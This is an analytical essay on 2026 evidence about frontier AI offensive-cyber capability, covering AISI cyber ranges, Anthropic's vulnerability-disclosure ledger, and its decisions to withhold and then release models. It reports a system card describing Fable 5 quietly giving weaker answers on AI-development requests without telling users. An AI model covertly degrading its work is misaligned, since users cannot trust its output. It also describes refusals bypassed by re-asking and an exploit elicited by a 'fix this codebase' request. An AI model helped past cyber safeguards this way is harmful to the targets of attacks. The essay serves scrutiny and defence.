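Safeguards do little once anyone can download a model, because users can remove them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. The better of the two, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on single tasks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

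They were also cheap to run. A full attempt on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of forecast because it had compared open-weight models with closed models from before the jump in April. None of the models in its July comparison came close to completing The Last Ones.

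### A hardened network in December

In April, AISI had promised tests on better-defended networks. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted attack route, so a model had to find its own.

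OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen runs are enough here because the results are so lopsided. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 12 is about 76%.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received a goal and no other guidance. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

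The network had automatic protection on its computers, but still no person or AI responding to the attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and an important Windows defence, which did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies today. The models did get past real security controls, which answers part of the objection from April, but an alert security team might still have stopped them. The NCSC nevertheless titled its publication on the result *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

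Mythos Preview has no published score on Zero Energy. AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test those of other companies. Mythos Preview would probably do worse than the two Astra models. Even its newer version failed 4 of 10 attempts on a network with weak defences and a planted route, while the Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs on a much harder one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had already overtaken Mythos Preview in June, completing 36.7% of the tasks in another test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

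Anthropic had expected newer models to overtake Mythos. In May, Logan Graham, who leads its testing around Project Glasswing, said that "within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb" next to them. Zero Energy suggests that this took about seven months.

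## Bugs confirmed, disclosed and fixed in real software

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners ran Mythos Preview on software in daily use, rather than on the prepared networks and flaws used in controlled tests. Finding a flaw in this software helps users only once the maintainers fix it. The partners mainly scanned their own code, and most published little about the results. Anthropic scanned open-source projects and publishes running totals for them, along with a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns open-source software.

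### The open-source findings on 22 May 2026

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. By then it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic gave these figures:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
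| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

The 530 disclosed flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked for raw reports. Anthropic counted 175 of these reports as high or critical based only on the model's assessment. It had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity.

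Anthropic also wrote that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" high or critical flaws in open-source code. This figure comes from applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings, which gives 3,873. People had confirmed 1,094 of these flaws. The other 2,779 are an estimate, which assumes that the same rate applies to the 4,450 unchecked findings.

That assumption is probably optimistic, because Anthropic said in April that it sent the most severe findings to reviewers first. If the unchecked findings held up only half as often, the total would be about 2,480. It would fall below 2,000 only if fewer than about one in five held up. The estimate also leaves out nearly 17,000 findings that the model rated medium or low, some of which reviewers might rate higher. So the April claim of "thousands" of serious flaws, which Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reports, looked reasonable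 in May, though people had confirmed only about a thousand.

Some of the confirmed flaws were serious. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate to a visitor's software. WolfSSL has fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number and a critical rating in Anthropic's ledger.

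### VulnCheck's audits

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has audited the ledger twice. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and which to fix first, so it benefits if customers find other sources unreliable. But Garrity used public entries, so anyone can repeat his count.

The first audit, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, came out on 9 June. The ledger then showed 27 fixed findings, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 88 published advisories. The ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only new one to which Anthropic had given a CVE number in April. Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit. Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace so far of 1,596 reports in about 60 days.

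The wording of Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, was part of the trouble. Garrity quotes one passage that promises details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. In another, Anthropic says it will generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Both can hold if Anthropic plans to publish a short notice first and the full details later, but outsiders would have trouble telling when it had missed a deadline.

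Anthropic added many entries in late August, and Garrity looked again in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that the model's findings had grown to 26,153, of which 2,736 were in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
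| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Only 0.8% of all findings had been fixed, as Garrity points out. The main reason is that about nine in ten had not reached a maintainer. Among the findings that the ledger listed as reported or fixed, about 9% had been fixed.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This argument is weak. According to the glossary in Anthropic's notes on the dashboard, a finding may be withdrawn because it was a mistake, because it duplicated a known issue, or because an edit moved it to a new entry. Even if all 245 withdrawn findings were mistakes, they would make up only 9% of the ledger, about what a 91% rate would predict. But maintainers had not yet settled most of the other findings, so the number of mistakes could still grow.

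The audit's criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping is more convincing. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202 as fixed, and the totals for published advisories didn't match either. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. In 18 cases the maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. This will probably happen more often the longer findings go unreported, since other people are searching the same code with similar tools.

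### The ledger in November

Anthropic updated the ledger again on 2 November. The May column below uses figures from Anthropic's 22 May dashboard, some quoted in a post to a security mailing list and others taken from a copy of the dashboard. The November column comes from the current dashboard.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
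| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone. The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but most still had none.

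By November, outside firms had not reviewed 63% of the reports that maintainers received, so the 94.2% rate doesn't cover most of them. In April, Carlini and colleagues had written that professional contractors were validating every report before it went out, and had promised to announce any change in advance. Anthropic disclosed in May that it was sending some reports unreviewed and said that maintainers had requested them. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the reasons for sending unreviewed reports.

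Anthropic also lowered its totals for reported findings between October and November, after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some bugs twice. The ledger now included about 95 public CVE records, including one for the FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had missed in June. Others were for flaws in the web server nginx, the PostgreSQL database, the Linux kernel and the OpenSSL encryption library.

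### How severe the flaws were

The model, the firms that Anthropic hires to review findings, and the maintainers can each rate a flaw's severity. Garrity compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both in the ledger. The model had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore gave a high or critical rating to between 47% and 56% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical.

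The hired firms agreed with the model more often. In May, they upheld its high or critical rating for 1,094 of 1,587 real findings (69%). A chart on the November dashboard, which covers 1,868 reviewed findings, shows that the firms upheld 96% of the model's high or critical ratings.

Some of the model's apparent improvement may come from which findings the chart includes. The chart covers only reviewed findings that appear in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting those that reviewers consider high or critical. Findings that reviewers downgraded are therefore less likely to appear, which would raise the rate of agreement. The May figure covers every finding that people had checked, so it is probably the better guide.

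Even the November chart shows that the model overstates severity at the top of the scale. It rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them. When the firms disagreed with the model, they chose a lower rating three times as often as a higher one. Despite this, the firms themselves rated 1,411 findings in the chart high or critical.

Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that the model does not have access to when it rates a flaw. Garrity suspects that Anthropic's instructions to the model are too generic, and criticizes the company for not publishing the measurements behind each rating. Either explanation could be right. A flaw in a rarely used feature may look alarming in the code but matter little in practice, and maintainers usually know which features people use.

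Maintainers' ratings are not a fixed standard either, because maintainers may become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability when reports pile up, as curl's maintainers did in 2026.

### Mozilla's 271 flaws in Firefox

In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. A post on Bruce Schneier's blog, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), called this "an extraordinary number". Mozilla used the model on code it maintains, so its own engineers confirmed and fixed all 271 flaws.

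Some people who checked Mozilla's security advisories got a count other than 271, the number of bugs Mozilla says Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under shared CVE numbers. Firefox 150 had three such groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs, so a reader could count three CVEs or 316 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found with other AI models, with fuzzers or by hand. The advisories confirm that Mozilla fixed enough bugs for its claim to be true, but they don't show which ones Mythos Preview found, so readers have to trust Mozilla on that.

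Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It found 271 of them with Mythos Preview and fixed those in a single release. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally, about a third with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third with other models and a third by methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for roughly 310 of the 423.

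Anthropic compares the 271 flaws with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, more than a tenfold increase. But Mozilla's method had also changed. After receiving Anthropic's first reports in February, Mozilla built its own system, in which many copies of a model searched different files at once and wrote test cases to prove each bug. Mozilla first ran this system with Opus 4.6 and found "an impressive amount of previously-unknown vulnerabilities". It credits its progress to both better models and better ways of using them. Without a figure for Opus 4.6 in the finished system, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview.

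Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla gives this rating to certain kinds of crash because it assumes a skilled attacker could exploit them, and it generally does not build exploits to check. As with the April exploits, one such flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser.

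Mozilla made twelve of its bug reports public earlier than usual. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20. Several let an attacker escape the sandbox, a layer of defence that Anthropic had left out of its April exploit test. When searching for these, the model was allowed to assume that an attacker already controlled the part of Firefox inside the sandbox. Mozilla's logs also showed many attempts that failed because of an earlier change to the browser's design. Both the successes and the failures are consistent with the ExploitGym results with defences switched on.

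### One vulnerability in curl

Sceptics most often cite the result from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but it was delayed for weeks. Someone else who had the model then used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May.

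The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that his security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, hardly any of which were false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found better or more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, but noted that he could speak only for one project.

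Stenberg's team had already used several of those tools, including AISLE's, and had fixed 200 to 300 bugs they found over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos Preview was therefore searching for bugs that those tools had missed. Stenberg acknowledges that this makes it unfair to compare the tools by the number of bugs found.

In a post from around the end of May, on the same blog as *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the next release already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Only one came from the Mythos report. Some of the others were probably in the code that the model had just scanned, which would mean it missed flaws that other researchers found within weeks. Those misses would support Stenberg's view better than the fact that only one vulnerability came from the report.

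The scan may not have shown the model at its best. According to the report, the model checked each suspected flaw by reading the source code. In Anthropic's and Mozilla's searches, it also ran the program to see whether the flaw was real. Running the program might have removed some of the false positives, but it would not have shown what behaviour curl's maintainers consider acceptable.

In November, curl had a larger test. Its maintainers had joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that looks for flaws in important open-source projects, and on 5 November they received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic does not seem to state which model the service uses. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

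| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, following the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

These results help explain how Anthropic and maintainers can describe the same work so differently. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, about the same as Anthropic's true-positive rate, but the maintainers judged only 11% of the reports to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's dashboard describes its reviewers as checking for "a real bug" in one place and "a real vulnerability" in another, and far fewer of the curl reports met the second standard.

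Curl is an extreme case because people and tools have examined it thoroughly, and its maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 reports low severity, so the model was not inflating small problems into critical ones. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

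### Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs

Anthropic's main example from its partners is Cloudflare. Anthropic says Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic published both the total and the comparison. Cloudflare's own account from four days earlier gives no total.

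Cloudflare writes that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumber solid ones. It set its system to report too much so that it would miss fewer bugs. A separate AI agent then tried to disprove each finding, and further steps merged duplicates and checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. If the false-positive rate was better than that of people, it was probably measured after this filtering, and so was partly due to Cloudflare's system.

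Cloudflare said other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs in that system. They usually stopped after describing a bug, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor ones into a working attack. It also wrote and ran code to confirm suspected bugs, which saved reviewers time. This agrees with the outside tests, in which the model's clearest advantage was building exploits.

Cloudflare had less success when it let the model write patches. A few patches that went into use fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Cloudflare therefore warns against trying to release a patch sooner by skipping a day of regression testing, which checks that a change has not damaged other functions.

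Anthropic says Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. It gives no breakdown, and outsiders can't check the figure as they can the open-source ledger. Confidentiality agreements limited what partners could share. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that partners had originally requested the agreements and that Anthropic later relaxed them.

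### Why there were so few fixes

In June Schneier was puzzled that almost none of the flaws had a patch. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the 37,966 findings, or 1.7%. Anthropic had not reported most of the unpatched findings to maintainers, who had received only 5,087 in total. Reviewers had judged 6,009 findings real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these. Some of the other 4,147 duplicated flaws that maintainers already knew about. Anthropic says it had not reported many others for lack of capacity.

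It is harder to explain why maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws they did receive. The 90-day disclosure window no longer explains this, though it was a good explanation in May, when Anthropic pointed out that most reports were still well within it. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and all of them were more than 160 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix. The share could be lower if many of them were duplicates, but Anthropic would have to have removed a great many for the window to be the main cause.

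Anthropic's statement that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average does not help either. That average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow cases that are still unpatched.

The count misses some patches because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic then has to find the patch by scanning the code with Claude, and nobody knows how many patches the scans miss.

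The evidence that maintainers are overloaded is much stronger. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. He was working about 50 hours a week before the increase, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours. These reports came from many people using many AI tools, so Mythos Preview was adding to an existing problem.

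Organisations with paid staff did much better. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that used the weaker Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers or a disclosure process. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million Anthropic fund in August to help secure open-source software. Anthropic had donated $4 million in April.

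Overrated severity probably makes the delay worse. A maintainer with little time has to read a long report to find out that an overrated bug is minor, and will then sensibly leave it until later. At curl, 11 bugs from the November scan, none of them an emergency, were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Severity cannot fully explain the delay, though, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical in May.

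This evidence supports the practitioners who said in April that fixing flaws was the harder problem. Anthropic now agrees and writes that progress depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds.

### The hashes from April

In April, Anthropic promised to release the documents behind its 15 hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw. On 17 July 2026, the technical post by Carlini and colleagues still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. Anthropic may still have been keeping its promise, because the deadline had not yet passed for any flaw reported after 4 March.

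It remains unconfirmed whether Anthropic met the 20 August deadline for flaws reported on the day of the announcement. The later ledger cannot be used to check this, because its entries use a longer version of the hash function and cannot be matched directly with the April hashes.

Some of the flaws may have become public anyway. The November ledger includes a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The flaw could cause memory access outside the permitted area on the host machine. It closely resembles the flaw in an unnamed "memory-safe" monitor that Anthropic described in April, but only the original file could prove that they are the same.

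## Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model, and its later release

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders time to fix important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Critics doubted in April that this was the real reason, and their doubts grew in June, when the company released a public version after only nine weeks.

### The argument for a head start

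In its 22 May update, Anthropic wrote that many AI companies would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. By this argument, keeping the model from everyone would have done nothing to prepare anyone for the next company's release.

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will fix bugs before they ship code. In the short run, they wrote, attackers could gain more "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". An attacker can use a new flaw at once, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and wait for people to install it. Anthropic initially gave the model to a limited group, hoping to let defenders start that work early.

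In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If it could have reliably blocked attackers' requests, it could have released the model to everyone, and more defenders would have had it sooner. It added that it looked forward to a general release "in the near future", once it had better safeguards.

The prediction about other companies came true within weeks, when GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview in one outside test.

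By late May, open-source maintainers had patched few of the flaws reported to them, while large companies moved faster. Anthropic wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The head start from withholding the model probably helped companies with paid security staff more than the volunteers whose code they use.

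### Answers to the charge of marketing

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people use AI, defended Anthropic on X within a week of the announcement. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Defends Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI Risk Warning* (2026), he thought anyone who used the latest AI coding tools would find the warning believable. He also doubted that "our product is dangerous and we need to alert the government" was much of a sales pitch to companies. He wrote that large institutions were taking the matter seriously and that their experts would have preferred not to have a new risk to worry about.

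His point about coding tools is the strongest because anyone with access to them could check it. Institutions' reactions are weaker evidence, since a bank's security staff may investigate a threat mainly because regulators and journalists are asking about it.

Blake Montgomery of the Guardian disagreed with Mollick about whether the warning works as a sales pitch. In an article reprinted in Low's *Anthropic's Mythos Warning Was Both Responsible* (2026), he accepted that the technology was powerful but called it clever marketing to tell people they can't have something because it is too strong. "Nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding," he wrote. Both could be right, because Mollick was considering whether a warning helps sell the dangerous product, while Montgomery was considering whether it makes people want the company's products in general.

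Dario Amodei said in Emily Chang's interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the model because of the risk of cyberattacks, even though releasing it would have helped the company commercially. He also said that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off access in China, when that was a significant share of its revenue.

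Amodei is probably right about direct sales, because a company that can't sell its best model loses whatever customers would have paid for it. He gave no figure for the loss, though, and any gain in reputation would have to be weighed against it. The Chinese example shows that the company has accepted a large cost for a policy before, but that evidence also comes from Amodei himself.

When Anthropic released the public version in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told CNBC that the company wanted to offer the technology with guardrails that let it do far more good than harm. She called this part of a "race to the top", Anthropic's term for competition in which careful companies push others to match their standards. Her comments explain Anthropic's aim but don't address doubts about that aim.

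### How Anthropic chose its partners

In May Anthropic described its first partners as organisations whose software is fundamental to the internet and other essential infrastructure, so that their fixes would protect many others. This is a sensible reason to choose Microsoft, Apple or the Linux Foundation, but it applies less obviously to a bank, because few outsiders install a bank's software. In Anthropic's example from a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which protected the bank and its customer but not other organisations' software.

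The list also overlaps with Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Chang named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the company's biggest backers, and all four were launch partners of Project Glasswing. When asked about their influence, Amodei said he had kept calling for limits on chip exports to China even though some chipmakers disagreed. Someone with no financial ties to the four would probably have picked most of them anyway, since together they run much of the world's cloud computing and make its most common browser and desktop operating system. But Anthropic made the choice alone, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the ties affected it.

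Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that on 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, which brought the total to roughly 200. A week later the company announced plans for a trusted access programme through which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner". It also said it was now deciding on access in consultation with the US government.

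### The charge of control

Sam Altman said in April that fear was a way to keep AI in a few hands. The writer and investor Om Malik made a similar complaint in June, comparing Amodei to the emperor Augustus, who relied on a founding myth to justify his power. Malik (2026) says Anthropic named the model and decides who may use it and what story people hear about it.

A Financial Times article summarised by AI Directory raised a more practical worry. If only some companies can tell customers that a top model has checked their products, being "Mythos-vetted" could give them an advantage over rivals. This would hurt small security-conscious firms most, because they might have equally good code but no way to prove it.

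Anthropic replied that the arrangement was temporary and that outsiders benefited too. In May it wrote that as many organisations as possible urgently needed to improve their defences. It offered qualifying customers the tools that its partners had used with Mythos Preview, adapted for models anyone could buy. These included a system that maps a company's code, sends copies of a model to scan it and sorts their findings. Tests by AISLE and others had shown that such a system can make an ordinary model much better at finding flaws, so the tools were useful, but they did not give customers Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits.

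The reply does not address Malik's main complaint, which was about who decides. Anthropic accepts in principle that it should not decide alone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. No such process existed in April, and when the government first intervened, Anthropic objected that the intervention had not followed one.

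### Opus 4.7 and the unauthorised access

Two events in April help show whether Anthropic acted as if it believed its own argument. In one, it publicly released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked such use, according to a note in Anthropic's later announcement of Fable 5. The company also started a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions for legitimate security workers such as penetration testers.

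One would expect this from a company that meant to release a stronger model once its filters worked. A filter failure on a weaker model does less harm, and the company can learn from it.

There were reports in April that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview. Withholding a model gains time only if access stays limited to authorised people, so the reports cast doubt on how well Anthropic could carry out its policy. They are weak evidence about its motives, because a company can sincerely fear a model and still guard it badly. They do strengthen the case Schneier and Lie had made that month for independent audits of companies that keep such models.

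### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to existing users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 9 June | 9 June |
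| Who could use it | Selected organisations | The public | Selected organisations |
| Requests about hacking | Allowed | Passed to a weaker model | Allowed |
| Price per million tokens read | $25 | $10 | $10 |
| Price per million tokens written | $125 | $50 | $50 |

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting Fable 5's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to lower the risk of missing a harmful one. It said the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

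In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but these tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. To test for such workarounds, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours of work. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks in individual requests for help with attacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

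These are good results for new safeguards, though most of them come from Anthropic's own summary. The institute's progress in a short time suggests that a team that spent longer might have succeeded. Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to help it catch such attempts early.

Researchers and developers objected to one restriction within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the 319-page system card described how Fable 5 would, without telling users, give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The critics said this broke a basic expectation of a product they were paying for. Their complaint gives some support to the charge of control, because people who build AI models include Anthropic's competitors, and a restriction is harder to challenge when users can't see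 it.

### Whether the model was too expensive to release

In April, Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. The best evidence for this explanation is a draft blog post that leaked in March. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" in the draft and was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. Fortune (2026) found the same point in the draft, along with a warning about serious cybersecurity risks and a plan to begin with a small group of users. Anthropic had therefore written down both reasons, cost and security, before the dispute began. The draft was meant for publication, so it doesn't show which mattered more inside the company.

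Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI, a rival with reason to stress the cost, told its investors that Anthropic lacked the computing infrastructure for a model of this size. According to AI Directory's summary, Bruce Schneier, who had no model to sell, also said that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand and might be unable to share Mythos more widely.

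Amodei's figures make a shortage of computing power likely. He told Chang that Anthropic had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue would grow about eightyfold in a year. The terms of the June release also suggest a shortage. Subscribers got Fable 5 at no extra cost for only two weeks, after which they would have to pay for their use until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

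But a shortage of computing power can't fully explain Anthropic's decisions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so a typical request should cost Anthropic about as much to serve on either. Yet the company sold Fable 5 to anyone and still restricted Mythos 5. The two differ in their safeguards, as you would expect if Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 for the reason it gave.

The two explanations are harder to separate for the period from April to June. By 9 June Anthropic had stronger safeguards and a model as good as Mythos Preview at 40% of the price. Either change could have allowed the release. Cost probably delayed a general release in the spring, and may have ruled one out, but it gives no reason to keep choosing users by who they are when all are willing to pay.

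### Gary Marcus's argument from the release

Gary Marcus took the release as proof that the April alarm had been false. Two months earlier, he wrote, Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, and its valuation had then jumped. By the time of the release, he wrote, the world had not ended and companies had begun to limit their spending on AI. He said Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door", suddenly treating the model as safe enough to sell.

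Several less hostile observers noticed the same contrast. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had released a public version under three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, found Fable 5 extremely impressive but sympathized with the cynics. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

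Anthropic says it had made release conditional on safeguards from the beginning. The condition was on record before June. The software company Creole Studios, in its account of the April announcement, reported that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before offering Mythos-class models at scale, and the May update repeated the point. Releasing a model once those safeguards were in place would be consistent with that condition.

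Anthropic was withholding the model during those two months, so both sides would have expected no disaster, and the quiet spring does not show that the model was harmless. Fable 5 still did not give the public the abilities that Anthropic had warned about, because it passes requests for exploits to a weaker model. To show that the alarm was false, Marcus would have needed evidence of what happens when anybody can use a model like Mythos Preview without such filters.

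Marcus has a better point about the timing. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and 18 days later it announced that its own were "robust enough for a general release". The May update had set no test for the safeguards to pass, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic had met its standard or lowered it. Anthropic later wrote that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, which makes rapid progress believable but also shows how much the company wanted to launch.

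### The government's intervention in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so the public knew its contents mainly from Anthropic.

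The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers and partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

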